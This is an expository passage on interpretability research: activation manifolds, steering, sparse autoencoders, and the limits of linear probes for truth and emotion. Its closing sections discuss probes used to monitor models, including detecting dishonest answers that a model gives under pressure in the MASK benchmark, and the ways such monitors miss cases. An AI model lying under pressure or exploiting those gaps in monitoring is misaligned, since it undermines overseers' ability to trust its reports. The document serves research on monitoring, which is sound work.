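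A second experiment avoids some of this by working backwards. The team chose a smooth path through the model's ordinary outputs and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The search covered 32 dimensions and did not use the fitted curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with that curve, the paths it found scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. Straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. This is better evidence that activations must lie near the curve for the model to give the answers in between, although the match for ages is loose.

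The team also assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid, an arrangement the model could not have learned in training, and gave the model long random walks across it. The activations came to form a curved sheet in the shape of the grid. Moving the activations along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the model's predictions in that direction on the grid and left the other coordinate almost unchanged, whereas moving them in a straight line again made the predictions jump. Curves can arise as a by-product of word statistics, as we saw earlier, but this arrangement came from the prompt.

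A last test used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along a straight line between two positions, the predicted car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, while following the curve moved it smoothly up the hill. The blurred frames are more independent evidence than the correlation of 0.99 that the paper reports between the two sets of distances in this network. That correlation deserves little weight because the team computed the "output" probabilities from the distances between activations, so the two sets were bound to agree.

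For many uses of steering, the choice of path doesn't matter. Both paths from Tuesday end at the same average activation for Friday, so either works if the only goal is the answer "Friday". Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* also acknowledges that adding a vector works when the concept lies on a straight line. The choice matters for intermediate values and for edits that should leave something else, such as the spread, unchanged.

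### What else an edit changes

Because of superposition, a subspace that matters for the count may also carry other features, so removing it can remove them too. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the count subspace is active at almost every token, which leaves little room for other features to share it. Removing the subspace left predictions elsewhere in the text undamaged, which supports their argument.

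The averages also mix count with line width, because a count of 120 can occur only in text at least 120 characters wide. Swapping μ₁₂₀ into the aluminum text could therefore change the model's estimates of both. The team found features that respond to the same counts but respond most strongly at different line widths. Averaging separately for each width would remove this confound.

An edit can also create an activation that no text would produce, in which case the output shows how the model responds to an unnatural activation. This affects straight-line steering most. On the flat circle, the point halfway from Tuesday to Friday has only 22 percent of the usual length. By Olah's account, it is still a valid point because it lies on the ray halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, at low intensity. Stretching it to full length would put it on the circle. Including this stretched version in a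 comparison would show how much of the failure comes from the direction of the points on the path and how much from their reduced length.

Changing the text instead of the activation avoids the problem. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the heads that count characters also respond to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. They inserted "@@" into the aluminum text without changing its line lengths. The heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, now also attended to "@@", and the model got worse at predicting the line break. Among 180 two-character strings, those that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break also tended to disrupt the prediction more. This confirms that the heads matter, but it is little evidence about the shape of what they read.

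All three studies also chose properties with an obvious order, and in most of the steering tests the model's answer was the property itself. It is still unknown whether the same holds for a property that shows only indirectly in the output, like the tone of a reply.

### Results that would favour each view

Researchers could test this directly in the line-breaking task. The regression probe uses one direction, w, out of the six. They could keep w·x at its value for 42 characters and change the other five coordinates to those of, say, 30 characters. If the model still broke the line before "aluminum", it would be relying on w. If it wrote the word, it would be relying on the other five coordinates. Researchers could check the result with the opposite edit, changing only w·x. Both edits move the activation off the curve, so they should be small at first.

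If Olah's view is right, stretching the activation's component in the count subspace should increase the model's confidence that the line has 42 characters without changing the count. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of this component as the model's confidence. If stretching it made the model act as though the line were longer, length would encode the count itself, and points along a ray through the curve would not all represent the same count.

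The strongest evidence for the sceptics would be a layer where a probe still reads the count accurately but removing the whole subspace has no effect. Removing only the probe's direction would not be a fair test, because a model could still use the property without it. On the bent hue circle, for example, the five remaining dimensions still give every hue a different position.

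## Is a manifold different from a family of one-dimensional features?

Every shade on the colour disk has its own ray, so we can describe the same activations as one manifold or as a large family of one-dimensional features, one per shade. Both descriptions can reproduce the activations exactly. To tell whether they are competing hypotheses, we need to look for a prediction on which they differ.

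Olah proposes a test to distinguish the two, using the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. If the circle is a continuous manifold, "midnight on Tuesday" should lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the model has seven separate features that happen to form a circle, the points between them need not represent anything.

### Features that can't be split

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, gives a statistical definition of an irreducible feature. A feature maps each input on which it is active to a point in a space of one or more dimensions. It is *reducible* if we can rotate and shift the axes so that its coordinates split into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions. The feature is *separable* if a and b are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b), as latitude and longitude might be. It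 is a *mixture* if b is exactly zero on some share of the inputs and the remaining inputs lie elsewhere, as would be the case for dog breeds with one direction each. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is *irreducible*.

A continuous hue circle is irreducible because one coordinate restricts the other no matter how we rotate the axes (when the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0), and because no straight line contains more than two of the circle's points.

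Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the team measures how close a feature comes to them. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and it is 0 when the feature splits into independent parts. The *ε-mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line or, in more dimensions, around a flat slice. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on either side of the line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from it.

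The mixture index can be calculated easily for ideal cases. If seven equally common days have orthogonal directions, six of them have zero component along the seventh's direction, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86. It is 2/7, or 0.29, for seven days at the corners of a flat heptagon, and about 0.22 for a continuous circle. Taken literally, the definition counts even the heptagon as a mixture, because a line through two of its corners contains two sevenths of the points, and this changes only if points also fill the gaps between the corners.

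The team used SAEs to find candidates without labels. Two dictionary directions can span the plane of a circle, but reconstructing almost any point on the circle would then use both, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE should instead learn many directions in that plane, with high cosine similarity between neighbours. The team therefore grouped similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes they formed.

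In GPT-2 small, this produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In one plane of the weekday group, the mixture index was 0.475 and the separability index 0.95 bits. Among 1,000 groups, the weekday, month and year circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility, though combining the two indices differently put the months 105th. The team had already picked these circles out by eye, so the ranking is more a check on the indices than a blind discovery. The team found few other interpretable examples and doesn't know why.

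The largest principal component in these groups was usually intensity, which made each shape more like a cone than a circle. We would expect this if every day has a ray.

### Weekday arithmetic

The team then asked models to complete sentences like "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
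| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 scored at about chance despite its tidy circles, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

For the other two models, the team reduced the activation at the day's token to five principal components and trained a probe with two outputs, the cosine and sine of the day's angle on a circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they set these outputs to Thursday's point on the circle and the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's output from Monday's answer toward Thursday's almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation did. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt.

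At layer 8 of Mistral, a probe confined to the plane that the SAE had found also changed the model's scores, by an average of 2.01, somewhat less than the ordinary circular probe's 2.58. But when the team reused both probes at layer 6, the probe confined to the SAE's plane still had an effect of 2.32, while the ordinary one had almost none.

Two dimensions are therefore enough to represent the day of the week. To see how Mistral uses them, the team also tested points inside and outside the circle, up to twice its radius, and concluded that the angle encodes the day. This result is consistent with both the picture of rays and seven separate directions in one plane. If the model outputs the day whose direction has the largest dot product with the point, the borders between days are straight lines out from the centre, so the angle alone determines the day.

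The last experiment by Engels and colleagues came close to Olah's test. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations in the plane of the seven unmodified weekdays. The early versions moved towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next.

This is good evidence that the gaps mean something, but a mixture of two discrete features would look much the same. If "very late on Tuesday" activates Tuesday strongly and Wednesday weakly, the sum also lies between them. On a flat circle, the two accounts agree on the direction, since an equal mix of Tuesday and Wednesday points exactly at midnight. The directions differ only if the circle bends. On the circle bent through six dimensions, the sum of Tuesday and Wednesday has a cosine similarity of only 0.90 with the manifold's point for midnight, or about 26° apart. A plot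 of two principal components can't show that difference, and the team didn't test the in-between points by intervention.

### How sparse autoencoders cover a manifold

If models have manifolds, an SAE has to fit them into a list of directions. Bhalla and colleagues studied how five types of SAE do this at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens and kept only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. (At this layer, colours lay on a paraboloid with hue running around it, rather like the bowl on which a probe can isolate any shade.)

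For each known manifold, the team added SAE directions one at a time, choosing whichever explained the most of what was left. If an SAE captured the paraboloid of colours compactly, the reconstruction would stop improving at three directions, because the surface curves through three dimensions. (Our bowl's constant coordinate doesn't count, since it is the same for every colour.) In practice, the reconstructions kept improving well past the dimension of each manifold's subspace. The SAEs had preserved the geometry but spread it over a larger and partly redundant set of directions.

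Plots of each direction's strength against the true value show which values it responds to. Many directions responded to a single stretch of the manifold and faded smoothly at the edges, where they overlapped with their neighbours. This pattern is called *tiling*. But some directions respond to several separate stretches. When the property was the year, most SAEs learned some directions for the decade and others for the last digit, which respond once every ten years.

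A list of tiles does not show which ones belong together. The team tried to recover the groups for colours, days and temperatures using five measures of similarity. Cosine similarity between directions, which Engels and colleagues had used for their search, failed to separate the groups. Measures of which directions are active together, or exclude each other, worked better. One came from an Ising model, a tool from physics that estimates how strongly each pair interacts after accounting for all the others. The test was small, with only three directions per manifold, but the result makes sense because the tiles for red and green can point in quite different directions and still belong to the same disk.

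*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that an SAE that can use fewer directions at once than a feature's subspace has dimensions must split the feature among many directions to reconstruct it accurately. For example, if hue lies on a flat circle and the SAE can use only one direction at a time, four evenly spaced directions miss 18 percent of the squared length on average, eight miss 5 percent and 24 miss 0.6 percent. Each doubling of the number of directions cuts the error to roughly a quarter, so adding more can always improve the reconstruction.

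### When tiles crowd out rarer features

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* works out when an SAE would spend its directions on this at the expense of rarer features. Suppose that the i-th most common feature occurs with a probability pᵢ proportional to i^−(1+α), and that nᵢ directions reduce its loss to nᵢ^−β. The SAE has N directions in total and minimises

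Σ pᵢ·nᵢ^−β, with Σ nᵢ = N

At the best allocation, one more direction would help equally whichever feature received it, which makes nᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). If β is greater than α, the number of features that receive at least one direction grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, most of the dictionary goes to common features, and the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, an SAE a hundred times larger finds about 40 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, with β far below α, an SAE with 100 million directions found 3 million features.

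A hue circle may not cause much trouble. In our calculation its error fell as 1/n², so β is 2, well above the α of 0.5 in that simulation. For a manifold with D dimensions, the same reasoning gives β = 2/D, so the trouble would start above four dimensions, where β falls below α. This ignores the reduction in sparsity penalty that the SAE gets from using narrower tiles.

The paper doesn't settle whether real SAEs have this problem. Reassuringly, it also reports that SAEs stopped tiling early when the toy manifolds varied in intensity as well as position. This is probably because each SAE direction works like a probe with a threshold, and on a flat circle no threshold can isolate a narrow range of hues at every intensity. Bends in the manifold make such thresholds possible, which may be why Bhalla and colleagues still found tiles in Llama.

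### Blocks of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, change the unit itself. Their block-sparse featurizers learn a dictionary of blocks, each with a few directions. For every activation, the method calculates a short list of coordinates z_g in each block g, keeps the blocks in which that list is longest as a vector, and rebuilds the activation as

x ≈ Σ z_g·D_g

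where D_g holds the directions of block g. The length of z_g measures how strongly a feature is present, and its direction shows which value the feature has. A single block of three could hold the whole lifted colour disk. Since using all three directions costs no more than using one, the method has less reason to tile.

No axis within a block is special. If we rotate the directions in D_g and rotate z_g to match, the product D_g z_g stays the same, and so does the length of z_g, which determines whether the block is active. The squared length is a quadratic function of the activation, so no linear probe can compute it. Bilinear autoencoders, a related method, build their whole dictionary from quadratic functions.

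Fel and colleagues argue that using blocks reduces the number of bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 blocks of three directions each, and 20 blocks are active. Naming the active blocks takes about 205 bits. An SAE with the same 30,000 directions, three of them active for each feature, would need about 620 bits to name the 60 active directions. If the SAE instead tiled each manifold, with one active direction per feature, it would need only about 236 bits, but its reconstruction would be coarser. Which method needs the fewest bits in total depends on how many more it takes to correct the remaining error.

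On DINOv3, an image model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity the team tried when it allowed an error of 20 percent. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when blocks could use 16 dimensions each, they used only about three on average. The team studied only image models, and it suspects that the average is about three because these models' tasks are visual and spatial.

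InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has a well-known family of neurons that detect curves, each for a narrow range of orientations. An SAE splits the family even more finely, but with the block method, one block covered every orientation. Waves with one, two and three peaks per turn made up 59, 18 and 12 percent of the block's variance, so it closely resembles our bent hue circle.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the SAE's many curve features come from the method, not the network. That seems right for the SAE, but the network's neurons are different. Each neuron sets its negative values to zero before passing the result on, so the network treats the neurons' directions differently from others in the same subspace, even though the orientation they encode is continuous.

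Blocks can also mislead. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) built artificial activations from 64 straight features and 64 curved ones, so they knew the true features. The table shows the average share of each feature's variance that a single recovered unit explained. The second column is for data in which some features tended to occur together.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
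|---|---|---|
| SAE, single directions | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, directions grouped afterwards (better of two methods) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Some manifolds still split, nearly always into two blocks at right angles. Different manifolds split in different training runs, and each feature ended up in a single block in at least one of ten runs. Preventing overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. Some blocks also combined unrelated straight features, with up to three in one block. A three-dimensional block therefore doesn't prove that there is a three-dimensional feature, just as twenty SAE directions don't prove that there are twenty features.

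### A theorem for discrete features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives mathematical reasons to think that some directions are the right ones. It assumes that every activation has the form

f(x) = A·z(x)

where each column of A is the direction of one feature, or atom, and z(x) lists their strengths. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input.

The theorem needs two further conditions. First, the directions must be distinct enough that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. Second, every set of K atoms must occur together, with strengths too varied to fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces. Under these conditions, any other equally well-behaved dictionary that reproduces every activation with the same number of atoms and the same K must be the same dictionary in a different order. No equally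 well-behaved dictionary can reproduce every activation with a smaller K, and one with fewer atoms must use at least 2K of them on some input.

If a model's features were like this, a probe direction could be right or wrong in a strong sense, so it matters whether a continuous manifold can meet the conditions.

Making every shade an atom violates the first condition. Two hues 1° apart on a flat circle have vectors only 0.017 apart, so γ would have to be almost zero. Using fewer atoms doesn't help if the flat circle is centred on the origin. If one input contains only a hue and another contains only the opposite hue, with strengths z and z′, their activations cancel, so A(z + z′) = 0. Since z + z′ has at most 2K non-zero entries, the first condition implies that z + z′ = 0. Strengths are never negative, so z and z′ must both be zero, which contradicts the assumption that each input contains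 a hue.

The lifted disk gets further. Draw a triangle around it with corners at hues of 0°, 120° and 240° and a saturation of 2, twice that of any real shade. Using the corners as atoms, we can build every shade from the three strengths

(1 + r·cos(θ − β))/3

where β is the hue of the corner. None of these is ever negative. But a triangle with corners at 30°, 150° and 270° works just as well, and so does any other rotation, so the atoms aren't unique.

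The variety condition fails here because the corners at 0° and 120° occur without the third at only one hue, 60°, where the disk touches the triangle's edge. If real shades filled the entire triangle, they would determine its corners and the theorem could apply, but a round manifold has no corners.

How much of a real model's activation is made of atoms has to be measured, and the results support the theory fairly well. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on two text-embedding models. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This doesn't rule out tiling by itself, because four evenly spaced tiles on a flat circle are enough to give any direction on it a match that good.

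However, SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components. When the team counted only pairs in which neither direction had a second possible match, the range was still 25 to 57 percent. Dense tiles would usually have several close neighbours, so many of these directions do look like separate units.

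The team also used the strengths of twelve month-related SAE features, and nothing else, to recover a loop of the 366 days of the year. Eight colour features gave a similar structure for 374 colours. This shows that a curve in the activations is compatible with one-dimensional features. But features that each covered an overlapping part of a true manifold would produce the same loop, and the team chose the features by inspection. Every date input also contained the name of its month, which may be why twelve features were enough.

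### Two descriptions, one shorter than the other

Engels and colleagues point out that a multidimensional feature is always a sum of one-dimensional ones. Their hypothesis is stricter than the older one-dimensional hypothesis because it adds a claim about which directions belong to a single feature. In that sense, a manifold can be both one multidimensional feature and a family of one-dimensional features, and the choice between these descriptions depends partly on which is shorter.

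Describing the bent hue circle as a manifold takes six directions and a formula. Describing it as a family of rays that comes within 5° of every hue takes 36 directions, plus a record of which ones are neighbours and that they don't normally occur together. For dog breeds, no description is shorter than a list, unless the model also arranges the breeds by size or ancestry. For weekdays, a list of seven points is only slightly longer than a description of a circle, and the circle is the better description only if the model uses it to count days or to place midnight.

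### When a probe's direction is special

If a feature is discrete in the way the theorem requires, a successful probe can identify a real unit. Other methods should then find the same direction in different data and at different dictionary sizes. The comparison should use the probe's pattern instead of its weight vector, which may differ from the feature's direction in order to suppress noise.

On a smooth manifold, only the researcher's labels distinguish one ray from the next. The probe's readings are still accurate, but they don't show that the model divides colour where English does.

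Some values on a manifold may still be special. Weekdays without a time of day occupy only seven points on their circle, so there is more reason to give Tuesday its own ray than to give one to eleven o'clock on Tuesday night. The same could be true of "orange" if text mentions it so much more often than nearby shades that activations cluster there. A direction can also be special because the network applies a cut-off along it, as with the curve-detecting neurons.

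To test whether the model represents orange (a hue of 30°) as a unit, a researcher could train probes for every 5° of hue from 20° to 40°, using the same range of negative examples relative to each target. If accuracy, margin and the effect of steering all changed smoothly with hue, 30° would be an arbitrary point in the range. A sharp peak at 30° that remained when every hue had the same number of examples would suggest that the model does represent orange as a unit.

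## What one probe misses when truth or emotion has several dimensions

Researchers also train probes for truth, honesty or fear, often hoping to monitor what a language model is doing. Such a probe can give a false alarm on a neighbouring value, as when a probe for orange responds to red. It can also miss cases that its training data didn't cover, as when a probe whose only examples of orange were bright misses dark oranges. Both errors lower the same accuracy score, but they need different remedies.

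### Truth and negation

Truth looks like a property with one direction, since a statement is either true or false. But probes trained only on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", often fail once a statement contains "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced this failure to a second direction. They approximated the activation at a statement's last token as

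x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Moving along t_G takes any statement from false to true. Moving along t_P does the same for affirmative statements but takes negated ones from true to false.

We can draw this as a square, with t_G pointing right, t_P pointing up and both of length one.

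| Statement | Corner | Reading along the diagonal, t_G + t_P | Reading along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | Top right | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | Bottom left | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | Bottom right | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | Top left | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements gets examples from two opposite corners, so it learns the diagonal between them. Both negated statements project to the middle of that diagonal, where the probe can't tell them apart. A vertical boundary would have separated every true statement from every false one, so one direction is enough here, but affirmative examples alone don't determine which one.

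The position along t_P reflects whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed, because τ·p is +1 exactly when it would be. The model may link Paris with France before it processes the negation.

In Llama 3 8B, at layer 12, t_G separated true from false statements of both forms with an AUC of 0.98. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every true-false pair the wrong way round. The statements covered six topics, including the locations of cities and the classes of animals. Two principal components explained over 60 percent of the variance related to truth, but only about 10 percent of the variance in the raw activations. Adding German translations and statements with "and" or "or" revealed no significant third component. Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models had similar subspaces.

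Separating out t_P made little difference on new topics. With both affirmative and negated statements in the training data, a classifier built on t_G reached 93.9 percent accuracy on held-out topics, and ordinary logistic regression reached 94.6 percent. The separation helped when Llama 3 8B played roles such as an estate agent with a motive to hide a termite problem. On 104 clear-cut lies and honest answers, the classifier was right 94 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the mean difference and 79 percent for logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions, and they did not test this by intervention.

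### A second dimension that fades with depth

The square has equal sides, but the argument also works when they differ. If a probe uses the mean difference between true and false affirmative statements, the gap it leaves between true and false *negated* statements is proportional to

|t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe works on both affirmative and negated statements when t_G is longer than t_P. If t_P is longer, the gap is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

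Both cases occur within one model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and of three other models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the Llama model, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10 percent. If we take these shares as squared lengths of orthogonal vectors, the gap between true and false statements should be 58 percent as large for negated statements as for affirmative ones, with the opposite sign. At layer 12 the two shares were equal, at about 33 percent, and after that t_G explained more than t_P.

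Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth. This seems right for simple facts, and it explains why results from one layer can mislead. *Truth is Universal* used the layer with the largest separation between true and false, which happened to fall in the transition. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe, and tested six Llama models at one layer each. A difference between models could therefore also reflect how far each had processed the negation by that layer.

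The coverage problem returns with harder statements. In one task, with statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. A linear probe could therefore read the answer from the activations, but not along the direction learned from the shorter lists. The arithmetic results are less clear. Probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three, but with one of the prompts even a probe trained on three operations reached only 0.59, so the activations may have contained little that any linear probe could detect.

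The wording around a statement also affects the probe. When the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, the probes for simple facts were almost orthogonal to those trained without the question. Weight vectors can rotate for reasons that have little to do with truth, such as a change in covariance, but the probes trained without the question also lost accuracy sharply at some layers when it was added.

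*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate "is true" and "is false" probes and found that they were not opposites. Their effective rank was 1.93 for the better method, where 1 would mean opposite vectors and 2 would mean orthogonal vectors of equal length. On the usual definition of effective rank, 1.93 corresponds to an angle of about 120°. This may partly reflect the set-up, because the probes had more than two classes, and the averages of three equally separated classes also point 120° apart. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) studied how small models build and degrade a truth direction. Removing the component parallel to the truth axis made truth easier to read again in 17 of 18 interventions on the models' blocks, while removing a random direction changed nothing. So truth can become harder to read as activations pass through a network.

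### What a probe for fear responds to

Psychologists often place emotions on two axes: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so a probe that uses only these two axes would confuse them as easily as a probe for orange confuses orange with a nearby red.

Emotion vectors in language models vary along more than two dimensions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average over all emotions. Because this contrasts fear with the whole range of emotions, the fear vector does not simply detect emotional text. The first two principal components correlate with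 human ratings of valence (0.81) and arousal (0.66), but they explain only 26 and 15 percent of the variance. If two emotion vectors of typical length had the same position in the plane of these components and nothing else in common, their cosine similarity would be about 0.41. A fear probe would then give such a neighbour about 41 percent of its reading for fear, rather than the 100 percent it would give if the vectors varied only in this plane.

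The emotion vectors for fear and anxiety cluster together, and those for "afraid" and "nervous" both make the word fragment "trem" more likely. A high reading for fear is therefore good evidence of some emotion in this cluster. To decide which one, a researcher would have to compare the readings of several vectors, as with a family of colour probes.

A probe's reading for fear can also rise when the user has expressed none. In one prompt, a user felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg raised the reading for "terrified" in later layers. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track whichever emotion concept matters for the text at that point, not a lasting state of the user or the assistant. As with truth, early layers gave similar readings for "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion, measured at the emotion word, but by the late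 layers the negated reading had fallen almost to zero.

### A circle, a V or neither

According to an old idea in psychology, emotions form a circle around a neutral centre. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, report such a circle in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They computed mean differences between emotional and neutral texts, asked each model to rate the valence and arousal of 27 emotion names, and fitted two axes to the ratings.

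The evidence for a ring is rather weak. In Llama, the fitted positions correlate with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, so they largely reproduce the layout of the ratings. Roundness was measured as the average distance from the fitted centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. The three models scored 4.08, 3.13 and 2.76, while points scattered evenly over a filled disk would score about 2.8. In a more independent test on 44,728 English words, positions correlated with human ratings at 0.71 along the valence axis but only 0.23 for arousal.

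The team also steered Llama in 12 directions around the plane and scored the generated text for valence and arousal, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The strongest push towards pleasant emotions raised valence by 0.75, and the opposite push lowered it by 0.73. Pushing towards high arousal raised arousal by 0.50, but pushing towards pleasant emotions raised it almost as much (0.49), and even pushing towards unpleasant emotions raised it by 0.22.

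The directions in the plane affect what the model writes, but this doesn't test whether the emotions form a circle. The same 12 steering interventions could have the same effects if the emotions lay on a ring, a disk or a cross. A proper test would steer the model from joy to fear along the ring and along a straight line, then compare the emotions that appear on the way, as researchers have done for weekdays. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) trains a language model's embeddings to form a circle, which can show that the arrangement is possible but not that it arises without such training.

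Arousal rises at both ends of the valence axis, which suggests that emotions form a V with neutral at the tip. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports that shape in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Within the plane, a linear probe can give its highest reading to a neutral point at the tip of a V, but not to one at the centre of a ring.

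Choi and Weber trained a probe for each pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between the two. In Gemma the variation was spread over about 17 dimensions. This is weak evidence against a simple shape, because 20 emotions can span at most 19 dimensions, and they come close to that whenever all the distances are nearly equal. Gemma's average accuracy was above 0.9 in every layer and can't exceed 1, so the measure itself makes the distances similar.

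They also steered LLaMA between anger and joy, either directly or by adding one vector towards neutral and a second towards the target. They report that probe directions shifted the tone of the generated sentences. The two-vector method is meant to follow the V, but if both vectors are added at the same layer, the effect is the same as adding their sum, and the activation never passes through neutral.

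The data on mistakes are more directly useful for monitoring. When a model misclassified a text, its activation tended to lie between the correct emotion and the one it named. A method based on distances from the boundaries between emotions predicted whether Gemma's answer was right with 77.6 percent accuracy, compared with 69.4 percent for always choosing the more common outcome. A reading near a boundary therefore suggests that a neighbouring emotion may be involved.

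### How many examples, and how varied?

A probe can also miss a property because all its examples express the property in the same way. Keeman (*Whether, Not Which*, 2026) objects that studies of emotion in language models use texts with explicit emotion words, so a probe may have detected the word "devastated" instead of the emotion. This objection applies less to the Claude study, whose vectors also responded as expected to 12 situations that did not name the emotion.

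A made-up example shows how much variety matters. Suppose fear of danger and fear of embarrassment share one direction, and each adds another of its own. All three directions are orthogonal and have length one, and texts without fear average zero. We train a mean-difference probe on ten fearful texts, put the threshold halfway between the classes, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the test examples.

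| Texts about embarrassment, out of ten | Margin for danger | Margin for embarrassment | Embarrassment missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | under 0.1% |

Adding one example of the second kind removes most of the misses, while adding a thousand more texts about danger would remove none. But a random sample can easily leave out a rare kind. If a kind makes up 5 percent of cases, ten random examples have a 60 percent chance of missing it, and it takes 59 to bring that chance below 5 percent.

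Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes with one to ten positive examples. The two tasks were detecting spam emails from Gemma-2-9b's activations and detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it states when asked neutrally. They compared linear probes, probes on SAE features, probes that measure similarity to each class's average, and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

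Using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of equal numbers of each class raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost vanished. The benefit did not clearly carry over to spam in text messages, where the AUC rose by 0.012 but the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell by 3 percentage points. We would expect this if extra negatives mainly help a probe reject negatives, since they can't provide examples of a kind of positive missing from its training data.

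Doubling the number of positive examples by adding ones written by another language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but using ten or twenty times as many made the average probe worse. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, so they added little variety.

Deliberately varied training data does not always make a probe generalise. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a 15-emotion probe on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention what they felt. Its held-out accuracy was between 39 and 83 percent, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But on natural documents, the passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion. All the dialogues came from a few sets of prompts, and the probe had probably learned their peculiarities. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which truth probes transferred better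 between tasks after training on more than 40 varied datasets.

Neighbours are harder to notice because test sets often contain few of them. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally, so that the probe would detect dishonesty rather than ignorance. But on such questions dishonest answers are normally false and honest ones true, just as truth and t_P coincide among affirmative statements. A probe for falsehood could therefore score equally well, but it would also flag every honest mistake. Testing the probe on honest mistakes would show whether it had learned dishonesty or falsehood, and adding them to the negative training examples would help correct it.
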